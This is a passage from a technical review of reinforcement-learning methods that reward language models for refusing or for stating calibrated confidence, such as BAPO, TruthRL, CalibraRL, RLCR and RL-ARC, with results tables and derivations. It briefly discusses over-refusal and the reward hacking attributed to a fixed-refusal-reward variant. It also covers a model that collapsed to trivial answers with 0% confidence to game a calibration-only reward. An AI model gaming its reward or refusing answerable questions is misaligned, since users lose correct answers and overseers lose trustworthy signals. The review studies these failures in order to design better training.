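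BAPO therefore adds rules for switching the reward off. During an *exploration stage*, refusals earn the reward only if they fall below 5% of replies, an exception meant to keep them from disappearing. When the validation score has not improved for five steps, a *plateau stage* begins and the reward generally applies. If a group then contains neither a right answer nor a refusal, the program samples up to two more rounds of replies. The reward also stays off for any question on which the eight replies give four or more different answers, because BAPO treats this variety as a sign that the model is still exploring. This last rule is debatable for factual questions. Disagreement between replies is also one of the better signs that a model doesn't know the answer, so the rule withholds the reward where a refusal may be most appropriate.

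In a run with a 14-billion-parameter model, refusals fell from 20% to 5% during the first 60 steps while the correctness reward rose from 0.3 to 0.5. Refusals then rose above 25%.

The training set had 5,000 questions from HotpotQA and the similar 2WikiMultihopQA. The tests used 725 questions from these two sets plus MuSiQue and Bamboogle. The table gives average percentages over the four sets. Precision is the share of attempted answers that are right.

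| Qwen2.5 model | GRPO accuracy | BAPO accuracy | BAPO precision | BAPO reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 45.1 | 44.8 | 52.9 | 51.3 |
| 7B | 51.7 | 50.5 | 57.8 | 56.7 |
| 14B | 56.6 | 54.0 | 65.7 | 63.3 |

BAPO's formula for reliability uses precision where BARREL's uses truthfulness, which makes it equal to accuracy × (1 + refusal rate). Random refusals lower this score, so BAPO's gains of 5 to 7 points over plain GRPO, which never refused, must come from choosing which questions to refuse. BAPO did tend to refuse harder questions. The GRPO-trained models failed on 75% to 77% of the questions that BAPO refused, compared with 43% to 55% of all questions. Still, about a quarter of BAPO's refusals were on questions that the GRPO model could answer.

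### What each part of BAPO contributes

The ablations used the 3B model.

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Refusal rate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full BAPO | 44.8 | 52.8 | 16.8 | 51.3 |
| Without switching off by question | 43.3 | 52.0 | 20.4 | 50.1 |
| Without any switching off | 37.8 | 56.0 | 35.2 | 49.0 |
| Fixed refusal reward of 0.5 | 30.6 | 62.4 | 53.1 | 44.8 |
| No refusal reward at all while exploring | 40.7 | 40.7 | 0.0 | 40.7 |

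The timing of the refusal reward matters most for accuracy. When the reward was never switched off, the model refused twice as often and lost 7 points of accuracy. Suspending the reward completely was worse for refusals, because the model stopped refusing during the exploration stage and the later reward had no refusals to reinforce. BARREL solves this problem with supervised training.

*BAPO* describes the version with a fixed reward as a simulation of BARREL and its 53% refusal rate as reward hacking, but neither description quite fits. This version had no supervised stage, and its rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for a refusal set the answering threshold at 0.5, twice BARREL's 0.25. It lost 39 right answers for every 100 extra refusals compared with full BAPO, which is below the break-even point of 50. Under the same rewards, its test results are worth 0.57 per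 question and full BAPO's 0.53. The model largely did what it was rewarded for. A lower fixed reward for refusals might have done much better, but *BAPO* didn't test one.

### TruthRL: adding labels for what the model knows

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the simplest fixed scheme, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions with web pages to consult, and tested on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. With retrieved documents, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's right answers from 37.7% to 44.4% and cut its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8%. Without documents, right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% and wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%.

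They then tried making the reward depend on whether the model could answer the question. Before training, the model answered each question 256 times, and a question counted as unknown if every answer was wrong. On unknown questions, a refusal earned 1 and any other response earned −1. The table shows the effect with retrieved documents, averaged over the four sets.

| Reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
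|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong only | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 |
| Right or wrong only, with labels | 50.0 | 38.3 | 11.7 |
| Three levels | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 |
| Three levels, with labels | 42.1 | 18.9 | 39.0 |

The labels helped when added to the reward that otherwise gave no credit for refusing. When added to the three-level reward, they lowered the share of right answers by 2.3 points without reducing errors. Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date because they describe the model before training. If the model learns to answer a question labeled "unknown", it still gets −1 for the right answer.

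The labels may also have added little. With 256 attempts, only questions the model can almost never answer qualify, and question C would almost never be one of them. When the model cannot answer a question, the group contains only refusals and errors, and GRPO gives the refusals the same advantage whether they earn 0 or 1. This supports a broader argument for fixed rewards, that GRPO already adapts them to the question. Under the three-level reward, refusals became more common over training in groups with no right answer and less common in groups that had one.

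Wei and colleagues also varied the fixed refusal reward on CRAG. The model refused 15.4% of questions when trained with a reward of −0.5, 24.0% with 0 and 33.7% with 0.5. The reward of 0 gave the best score, 37.2, but that score is right answers minus wrong ones, so it also counts a refusal as 0. If a refusal counts as half a right answer, the model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2.

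The method of judging correctness had a larger effect than any of these choices. When a rule-based program replaced the language model that normally compared answers with the references, the trained model refused about 96% of CRAG questions and got none right. The likely cause is that the program rejected correct answers because of their wording, a problem that also affects BARREL's string matcher. For example, the reference answer to a question about how often Lizzo has won a certain Grammy is a full sentence saying she never has, while the model correctly answered "0".

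### CalibraRL: estimating how reliable the answers are

CalibraRL, whose reward for answers combines ±1 with a squared-error penalty on their token probabilities, also replaces the fixed refusal reward with an estimate made afresh for each group. Zhang and colleagues begin by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then update this belief on the group's right and wrong answers, leaving out refusals. With R right and W wrong answers, the result is a Beta(1 + R, 1 + W) distribution. If q is the probability it gives to a success rate below 0.5, each refusal earns

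0.5 × (2q − 1)

Two right answers and four wrong ones give q = 0.77 and a refusal reward of 0.27. If the group contains only refusals, q is 0.5 and the reward is 0. The table shows this calculation for groups of eight with two refusals and six attempts.

| | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely number of right answers | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Refusal reward in that case | −0.49 | +0.27 | +0.49 |
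| Average refusal reward over all such groups | −0.44 | +0.13 | +0.44 |
| Expected reward for answering, before the confidence penalty | +0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |
| Better choice | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |

A fixed refusal reward of 0 leads to the same three choices. Both the average refusal reward and the reward for answering cross zero at p = 0.5, so the estimate widens the gap between answering and refusing without moving the threshold. The confidence penalty raises the threshold slightly. The estimate is noisy near the threshold. In 18% of groups for question B, at least four of the six attempts are right, so refusing earns a negative reward.

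Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 replies per question in their main runs. The percentages below are averages over Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, calculated from the scores the team reported.

| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, three levels | 42.2 | 20.3 | 37.5 |
| Llama3-8B, CalibraRL with refusals fixed at 0 | 37.7 | 16.1 | 46.2 |
| Llama3-8B, full CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 |
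| Qwen2.5-7B, three levels | 38.3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, CalibraRL with refusals fixed at 0 | 40.5 | 20.2 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full CalibraRL | 40.0 | 19.2 | 40.8 |

On Llama, CalibraRL's rate of wrong answers was 6.1 points lower than the three-level reward's, but its rate of right answers was also 6.2 points lower, which is no gain if the two count equally. On Qwen, CalibraRL improved both rates. The adaptive refusal reward contributed little to these changes. Compared with a fixed refusal reward of 0, it raised right answers minus wrong ones by 0.2 points on Llama and 0.6 on Qwen, with one random seed.

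Unlike BARREL, CalibraRL did better without a supervised stage. Precision fell by 8.6 points on Llama and 3.7 on Qwen when reinforcement learning started from a model already trained to refuse. Models without that training already refused many questions when prompted, so GRPO had refusals to learn from at the start.

### What a larger refusal reward does to right answers

*TIAR* sets the refusal reward to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of a group's attempts that are right. It also identifies a side effect of changing this reward inside GRPO. For example, a group for question C might contain one right answer, five wrong ones and two refusals.

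| Refusal reward | Right answer | Refusal | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| CalibraRL's estimate (0.44), without the confidence penalty | +1.73 | +1.03 | −0.76 |
| 1 − 2p̂ (0.67) | +1.54 | +1.15 | −0.77 |
| 0, with 1 − 2p̂ added to the refusals' advantage afterwards | +2.12 | +1.37 | −0.71 |

A higher refusal reward raises the mean and spread of the group's rewards, which weakens the signal from the one correct answer. On hard questions early in training, this makes the original problem worse. TIAR's remedy, shown in the last row, leaves the correct answer's advantage unchanged but strengthens refusals even more.

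The measured differences are small. Putting 1 − 2p̂ directly into the reward lowered accuracy from 67.1% to 66.3% on AbstentionBench, a collection of tests of when models should decline to answer. With the remedy, accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% for the fixed reward in that comparison, and the main refusal score improved on only 17 of 31 datasets. Adding only 0.3 of the adjustment made both measures collapse, which suggests that single runs of this kind can be unstable.

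### The case for each kind of reward

A fixed reward implies a risk preference that anyone can calculate from its values for right answers, wrong answers and refusals. BARREL's reward favours answering when the chance of being right is above 25%, and TruthRL's when it is above 50%. Readers who think a threshold is wrong for medical questions can object to it. BAPO's threshold can't be calculated from its reward values alone, because it also depends on how often the current model refuses, how varied its answers are and whether training has reached a plateau. CalibraRL has an explicit threshold, but changing it from 0.5 to 0.25 or 0.75 had little effect on the balance of right and wrong answers.

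Group estimates also need many samples. All attempts at question C fail 43% of the time in a group of 8, and 8% of the time in a group of 24. *REIN* (2026), which uses a group's replies to label mathematics problems as beyond the model's ability, found that increasing the group from 4 replies to 16 improved label accuracy by 11 points on school problems and 13 on competition problems. CalibraRL's precision rose by 5 to 11 points when the group grew from 4 replies to 32, although some of this gain may come from GRPO's advantages, which larger groups also improve.

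The best argument for an adaptive reward is that it can delay rewarding refusals while a model is still learning a skill such as searching, when its failures are poor evidence of what it will be able to answer later. BAPO's ablations suggest that this delay preserves accuracy, but it doesn't require a different reward for each question. A fixed refusal reward could be introduced after accuracy levels off, which would keep the confidence threshold for refusing easy to read, provided that the model still sometimes refuses by then. None of these experiments tested that approach.

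Che and colleagues propose removing refusals from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and whoever deploys it chooses the threshold below which the user sees "I don't know". In their language-model experiments, this improved accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered.

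## Squared-error rewards for a stated confidence

If a model answers every question and leaves the threshold to whoever deploys it, its reward has to make the stated number honest without weakening the incentive to be right. Damani and colleagues do both with one formula. They call the method RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards) and presented it at ICLR in 2026. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, a short analysis of what could be wrong, and a confidence c between 0 and 1. With z = 1 for a right answer and z = 0 for a wrong one,

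reward = z − (c − z)²

A right answer therefore earns 2c − c² and a wrong one −c².

### Why the best stated confidence is the true one

If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = 2pc − c² = p² − (c − p)²

The squared term is zero when c equals p, so the expected reward is highest when the model states p as its confidence. Any other value lowers the expected reward by (c − p)². When c equals p, the expected reward is p², which rises with p, so a model choosing between two answers gets a higher expected reward from the one more likely to be right.

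| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0.07 | **0.01** |
| 40% | 0.64 | −0.16 | 0.56 | **0.16** | −0.08 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | **0.81** | −0.09 | −0.63 |
| 100% | 1 | −1 | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.80 |

Stating 90% on question B lowers the expected reward by (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.25, from 0.16 to −0.09. An ideal learner answers all three questions and states 90%, 40% and 10%. A deliberate error with 0% confidence earns 0, as does a refusal that the program marks wrong. An honest attempt therefore always has a higher expected reward, though only by 0.01 on question C.

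The incentive to be right also grows with the stated confidence. At confidence c, a right answer earns 2c more than a wrong one, which is 1.8 at 90% and 0.2 at 10%. Damani and colleagues leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so this difference carries over into the update. Training therefore pushes the model only weakly towards the right answer on questions where it states a low confidence.

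The proof also covers other proper scoring rules, provided that at any stated confidence c, the penalty for a right answer exceeds the penalty for a wrong one by no more than the reward for correctness. For squared error, the difference is (1 − c)² − c² = 1 − 2c, which never exceeds the correctness reward of 1. The condition fails if the squared-error term gets more weight than the correctness term. It fails at any weight for the logarithmic score, because its penalties have no limit.

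### What the correctness term changed

Squared error had already served as a training signal without the correctness reward z. Damani and colleagues describe *SaySelf* (2024) as one such method, which optimized only calibration. Under squared error alone, an honest model whose answer has probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, or −0.09 on A, −0.24 on B and −0.09 on C. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is better than all three. Adding the correctness reward raises the honest model's average by p, to p − p(1 − p) = p².

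When Damani and colleagues adapted the older approach and trained a reasoning model on squared error alone, the model collapsed to writing empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which left it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

The other way to avoid this is to keep the answer out of the update, as *Rewarding Doubt* did with the logarithmic score. In *ConfTuner*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this with squared error and ordinary fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They minimize the average squared error over all confidence levels from 0 to 100, weighted by the probability the model gives to each. After training on HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.19 to 0.04, compared with 0.22 for a model they retrained with SaySelf's method. With Qwen2.5-7B, ECE only fell from 0.43 to 0.35.

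Damani and colleagues also tried a version that updates only the analysis and the confidence, starting from a model already trained for correctness. Accuracy held at 62.0% on HotpotQA and ECE was 0.08, but AUROC was 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right but very little about which answers were right. The researchers suspect that a model trained for correctness is a poor starting point, and that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer help each other.

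### Results on HotpotQA and beyond

The main runs started from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B and generated 32 replies per question. The training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one and a third with neither, so the text often indicated whether it contained enough information to answer the question. The main HotpotQA test includes both needed paragraphs for every question.

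For comparison, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the correctness-trained model's answers were right. They trained one version to minimize logarithmic loss and another to minimize squared error.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, six other sets | Brier, HotpotQA | Brier, six other sets | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other sets |
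|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 63.0 | 53.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| With classifier, logarithmic | 63.0 | 53.9 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| With classifier, squared error | 63.0 | 53.9 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| RLCR | 62.1 | 56.2 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

RLCR's accuracy on HotpotQA is 0.9 points lower, within the margin of error of about 3 points. Most of the improvement in the Brier score comes from getting the overall level of confidence right. A model that wrote "62%" beside every answer would score 0.235, so RLCR's ability to distinguish its correct answers from its incorrect ones accounts for only about 0.025 of the improvement. RLCR distinguishes them much better when some of the evidence is missing, as it was in training. On that test, its AUROC was 0.80 and its Brier score was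 0.19, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence. The squared-error classifier nearly matched it, with 0.79 and 0.20.

Outside HotpotQA, the averages hide large differences. The last column below is the Brier score for stating the model's overall accuracy beside every answer.

| Test of RLCR | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier of a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 60.8 | 0.73 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
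| SimpleQA | 12.1 | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.3 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.08 |

The method worked on TriviaQA, where the model had no documents to consult. On SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, the stated confidence changed too little. Assuming the calibration errors all go in one direction, the model's average stated confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA, where it was right 12% of the time, and about 61% on CommonsenseQA, where it was right 91% of the time. The squared-error classifier had a Brier score of 0.11 on SimpleQA, much better than RLCR's but no better than giving every answer the same confidence.

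RLCR's stated confidence on SimpleQA is still far more useful than that of the correctness-trained model. When asked who won an oceanography prize in 2018, the correctness-trained model gave a wrong name with 100% confidence. The RLCR model gave a different wrong name, but it noted that this person wasn't well known in the field and stated 25% confidence.

Accuracy on the six other sets rose from 53.9% to 56.2%, almost entirely because RLCR scored 6 to 7 points higher on the two mathematics tests. It scored slightly lower on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so the rise isn't a gain in factual knowledge.

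Damani and colleagues tested how much of the calibration gain came from the reward and how much from asking the model to analyse its uncertainty. Adding the analysis to the model trained for correctness lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing it from the RLCR model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and cut the average reply from 249 tokens to 113. The reward therefore accounted for most of the gain, and a developer who needs short replies can drop the analysis with a modest loss of calibration.

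Two other models gained less. OLMo-2-7B's ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but its AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.58. Qwen3-8B's ECE fell from 0.36 to 0.23, and its Brier score of 0.28 was still worse than the 0.24 that a constant confidence would score. Accuracy on HotpotQA changed by no more than a point for either model.

### Training on mathematics

A second set of runs used 15,000 problems with numerical answers from Big-Math, a large mathematics dataset. Averaged over three mathematics tests, accuracy was 72.7% with RLCR and 72.9% with the correctness-only reward, while ECE was 0.10 with RLCR and 0.26 with the correctness-only reward. The classifiers matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67 for RLCR. So RLCR has no clear advantage over a separate classifier on the kind of question both were trained on, except that it needs one model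 instead of two.

The uncertainty analyses in these runs were often generic. To improve them, Damani and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples with analyses by DeepSeek-R1. AUROC then reached 0.78, but accuracy on five unrelated tests was 43.8%, down from 50.9% without this stage. The model often reasoned to the right answer but then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%.

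Training on mathematics worked less well for factual questions than training on HotpotQA. The math-trained RLCR model without the extra stage had an AUROC of 0.67 on TriviaQA and 0.52 on SimpleQA, where its confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Weighting votes by confidence

When a model answers the same question several times, its stated confidences can serve as weights in a majority vote. If a model answers question B with 1921 three times, at 25% confidence each, and with 1934 twice, at 50% each, a plain majority vote picks 1921. The weighted vote picks 1934, which totals 1.00 to 0.75 for 1921.

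Damani and colleagues tested voting weighted by stated confidence with the HotpotQA-trained model on all seven test sets. On average, it beat a simple majority vote, the single most confident reply, and votes weighted by the probability of the text. They plot the gains but don't give the numbers. They also sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences, which improved the Brier score only modestly because the confidences were already similar.

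Voting also shows that a model's confidences are still sometimes inconsistent. When only one answer to a question can be right, its confidences in different answers should total no more than 100%. The totals clustered around 100% on HotpotQA but often exceeded it on unfamiliar datasets.

### From refusal penalties to a score for confidence

The RLCR reward can also be built from the refusal penalties of Kalai and colleagues, in which a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). Suppose the model states a confidence c, and a program then tries every threshold t between 0 and 1. If t is below c, the answer stands. If t is above c, the program replaces it with a refusal, which earns 0. Give each threshold a weight w(t) and add up the rewards:

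right answer: ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

wrong answer: −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t/(1 − t) dt

Setting w(t) = 2(1 − t) gives the RLCR rewards. The first integral becomes 2c − c², and the second becomes −∫₀ᶜ 2t dt = −c² because the factor 1 − t cancels.

With equal weights, w(t) = 1, the reward is c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one. The expected reward is then c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). Its derivative, 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − c), is zero when c = p, so this is a different proper scoring rule.

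Any weights that are positive at every threshold give a proper rule. At each threshold t, answering is worthwhile exactly when p is above t. Stating p counts as answering at those thresholds and no others, so no other stated confidence can do better. The rule also rewards accuracy, because at every threshold below p the expected value of answering is positive and grows with p, while the value of refusing stays at 0.

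The choice of weights decides how much a given misstatement costs.

| | A (p = 0.9) | B (p = 0.4) | C (p = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, honest confidence | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Equal weights, honest confidence | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.005 |
| RLCR, cost of stating 99% | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Equal weights, cost of stating 99% | 0.14 | 1.87 | 3.16 |

RLCR gives thresholds above 0.9 only 1% of the total weight, so its reward hardly distinguishes 90% confidence from near-certainty. A user who needs answers to be 99% reliable would want equal weights across thresholds, or weights that favor high thresholds. But equal weights, like the logarithmic score, give an infinite penalty for a wrong answer stated with 100% confidence.

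### Behaviourally calibrated reinforcement learning

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, use this derivation to design their training. They first rescale the reward at each threshold t to stay between −1 and 1. A right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 2t − 1. At t = 0.25 the refusal reward is −0.5, as in BARREL, and at t = 0.5 it is 0, as in TruthRL. The rescaling multiplies the original rewards by 2(1 − t) and then adds 2t − 1, so the RLCR reward is the equal average of these BARREL-style rewards over all thresholds, with refusal rewards ranging from −1 to 1.

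Wu and colleagues first kept the thresholds separate. The prompt stated a threshold, drawn at random for each training problem, and the reward used the matching penalty. This is close to what Yang and colleagues suggested for BARREL. The method failed in preliminary runs on mathematics because the model behaved much the same whatever the threshold. It refused too often even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and still gave wrong answers at t = 1. Wu and colleagues attribute this to noise from sampling thresholds. A stated confidence avoids this noise because the reward scores every reply on all the thresholds at once.

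The second version used PPO and about 17,000 mathematics problems to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct to state a confidence. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems, the trained model had an AUROC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 39.5%, compared with 0.79 and 36.1% for the same model trained only for correctness. The confidence term therefore did not visibly reduce accuracy.

Wu and colleagues then tested the model on SimpleQA without training it on factual questions. The calibration error in the table is a smoothed form of ECE that doesn't depend on the choice of bins. The last column is the share of questions on which the model, with a cut-off of 50%, either answers correctly or withholds a wrong answer.

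| Model on SimpleQA | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier | Handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.2 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 14.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, stated confidence | 5.8 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 54.7 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5 | 43.8 | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 72.9 |

The paper concludes that a model can learn calibration independently of factual knowledge. The ranking results support this, since the small model separates right from wrong answers better than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 4 did. But its level of confidence didn't transfer. It had a calibration error of 0.46 at 5.8% accuracy, so it stated around 50% confidence on questions it nearly always got wrong. Refusing every question would have handled 94% of them correctly, compared with the model's 54%.

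PPO also produces a second confidence estimate as a by-product. Its reward-predicting network is trained to minimize squared error, so the network's output at the end of a reply estimates p. On BeyondAIME this estimate was the best calibrated of all, with an error of 0.06 against 0.18 for the stated confidence. On SimpleQA its error was 0.67, so the stated confidence transferred better.

Wu and colleagues also asked the model for its confidence in each step of a solution, although the training data only had labels for final answers. They combined the step confidences into one number, by either multiplying them or taking the lowest, and applied the same reward to it. Ten steps at 80% each multiply to 11%, so the product can be suitably low for a wrong solution even when the model is overconfident in every step. The minimum is low only if the model gives at least one step a low confidence.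 Training with the minimum ranked correct steps above incorrect ones better than training with the product, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.74.

### RL-ARC: a second confidence for the reasoning

Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask for two numbers. The model states a confidence r that its reasoning is sound and a confidence c that its answer is right. The reward is RLCR's, minus a further penalty:

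0.4 × (c − r)² if the answer is right, 0.15 × r² if it is wrong

The first part is meant to keep the model from giving an answer high confidence when it gives the reasoning behind it low confidence. The second discourages high confidence in reasoning that led to a wrong answer. No one labels the reasoning as sound or unsound, so the final answer provides the only training signal for r.

With the extra penalty, RLCR's exact guarantee no longer holds. If the model has no information beyond p, the best answer confidence c is 89% for question A, 38% for B and 9.7% for C, each slightly below the true probability. The best reasoning confidence r is 85%, 24% and 2% respectively, and these values don't correspond to the probability of any particular event.

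Lee and Lee trained several models on Big-Math and compared the results with their own RLCR runs. For Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on mathematics rose from 54.8% to 56.5%, but most of that gain came from two more solved problems on a 30-problem test. On six sets of other questions, accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3% and ECE fell from 0.20 to 0.16. The table shows the factual tests for two of their other settings, where accuracy differed by at most one percentage point in each row.

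| Model and training data | Test | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, RL-ARC | ECE, RLCR | ECE, RL-ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | SimpleQA | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| | NQ-Open | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

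On Qwen3-8B, RL-ARC improved both measures on every test. On the HotpotQA-trained model, it ranked answers worse on all three tests, while ECE mostly fell. A general drop in confidence would produce this pattern in an overconfident model.

The ablation is consistent with this. With only the penalty on wrong answers, Qwen2.5-7B's ECE on the six non-mathematical sets was 0.15, the lowest of any version. Its AUROC was 0.53, no better than RLCR's 0.54. With only the penalty on right answers, ECE was 0.21 and AUROC was 0.55.

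To test whether lower confidence alone explained RL-ARC's better scores, Lee and Lee randomly shuffled its stated confidences among its answers. On the same six sets, ECE rose from 0.16 to 0.19 and the Brier score from 0.26 to 0.27, so it mattered which confidence went with which answer. The shuffled confidences still scored slightly better than RLCR's real ones, which had an ECE of 0.20 and a Brier score of 0.28.

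## Where training departs from what the reward asks for

A squared-error or logarithmic reward is highest when a model states its true chance of being right, but training may not teach the model to do this, as happened with the Qwen models in *Rewarding Doubt*. Some causes lie in how GRPO turns rewards into updates, and others in the replies it trains on.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, blame the last step in computing GRPO's advantage, which divides by the group's standard deviation. They study groups in which all replies share one outcome. In factual question answering, this happens when a model gives the same answer every time, so the replies are all right or all wrong and differ only in their stated confidence.

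Suppose a model gives one fixed answer to each of many questions like B, and 40% of these answers are right. For one such question, it writes eight replies, four stating 40% confidence and four stating 20%. Under the logarithmic score, the correctly calibrated replies, which state 40%, get the following advantages.

| Calculation | If the answer is right | If it is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
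| Subtract the group's mean | +0.35 | −0.14 | +0.05 |
| Also divide by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | −0.20 |

Without the division, the update favours an honest 40% over 20%, because 40% gains more when the answer is right than it loses when the answer is wrong. The division scales both differences to the same size, so the direction of the update depends only on which outcome is more common. Since these answers are usually wrong, the update favours 20% over 40%, and it would favour 10% over 20% for the same reason. On questions like A, it favours ever higher numbers. The model drifts towards 100%, 0% and 0% for A, B and C, although the score is highest at 90%, 40% and 10%. Squared error gives the same result in this example.

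Bereket and Leskovec calculate that in groups with many different confidences, the bias is small when the confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1. It appears once most replies state similar numbers and grows as those numbers become more extreme, so the drift toward extreme confidences reinforces itself.

Their first experiment used 10,000 artificial questions in 20 categories, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" outcomes. A minimal model learned to state a probability for each category. With ordinary GRPO, it stated the lowest available number, 1%, for every category with a rate below 50%, and the highest, 99%, for every category above. ECE was 0.24, compared with 0.002 without the division. One would expect an error of that size, since rates spread evenly between 50% and 100% average 75%, which is 24 points below 99%.

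They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether switching down a particular gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from a real laboratory screen.

| Training | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.29 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.04 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.04 | 0.72 | 67% |

The GRPO model's validation score began to fall early in training, but Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see where it would settle. Stopping at the best checkpoint would presumably have produced a less extreme model.

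Neither experiment involved factual questions. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, the same standard deviation applies to all of them, and this bias should shrink as the group gets larger. The bias also can't explain the remaining errors of the two best-documented methods, since *Rewarding Doubt* used PPO and Damani and colleagues left division by the standard deviation out of RLCR. But anyone who puts a proper scoring rule into a standard GRPO program should first check whether it divides by the standard deviation.

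### Supervised and reinforcement training on the same data

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that the problem is more general. Supervised training makes a model's probabilities match the frequencies in its data, whereas reinforcement learning moves probability towards whatever earns the most reward, even when its advantage is slight. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both ways on the same seven tasks, including TriviaQA without documents. For TriviaQA, they asked the model a follow-up question, "Is this answer correct?", and measured its confidence as the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

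The table sorts each model's TriviaQA answers by confidence, divides them into ten equal groups and shows the middle ones. All figures are percentages.

| Group, from least confident | GRPO: right | GRPO: confidence | Supervised: right | Supervised: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 17 | 0 | 15 | 23 |
| Fourth | 30 | 0 | 23 | 31 |
| Fifth | 44 | 1 | 44 | 46 |
| Sixth | 67 | 96 | 64 | 64 |
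| Seventh | 79 | 100 | 81 | 78 |

The supervised model's confidence rises gradually with its success rate, while the GRPO model's jumps from almost 0% to almost 100% around a 50% success rate. On TriviaQA, ECE was 0.05 after supervised training and 0.19 after GRPO.

However, the two methods optimized different scores. GRPO gave the follow-up answer a reward of 1 if "Yes" or "No" was correct and 0 otherwise. If the model says "Yes" with probability q about an answer that is right with probability p, its expected reward is

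pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

The reward is highest when the model is certain of "Yes" for p above 0.5 and certain of "No" for p below it, so a jump at 0.5 is optimal. ConfClip's formula likewise rewards certainty when applied to a stated confidence. Before this training, the model already switched to near-certain "Yes" on groups of answers that were right only about a third of the time, so GRPO moved the jump closer to 0.5. The supervised loss on the word "Yes" or "No" is the logarithmic score applied to q, which is best at q = p. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using a proper scoring rule, but only weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't work with one.

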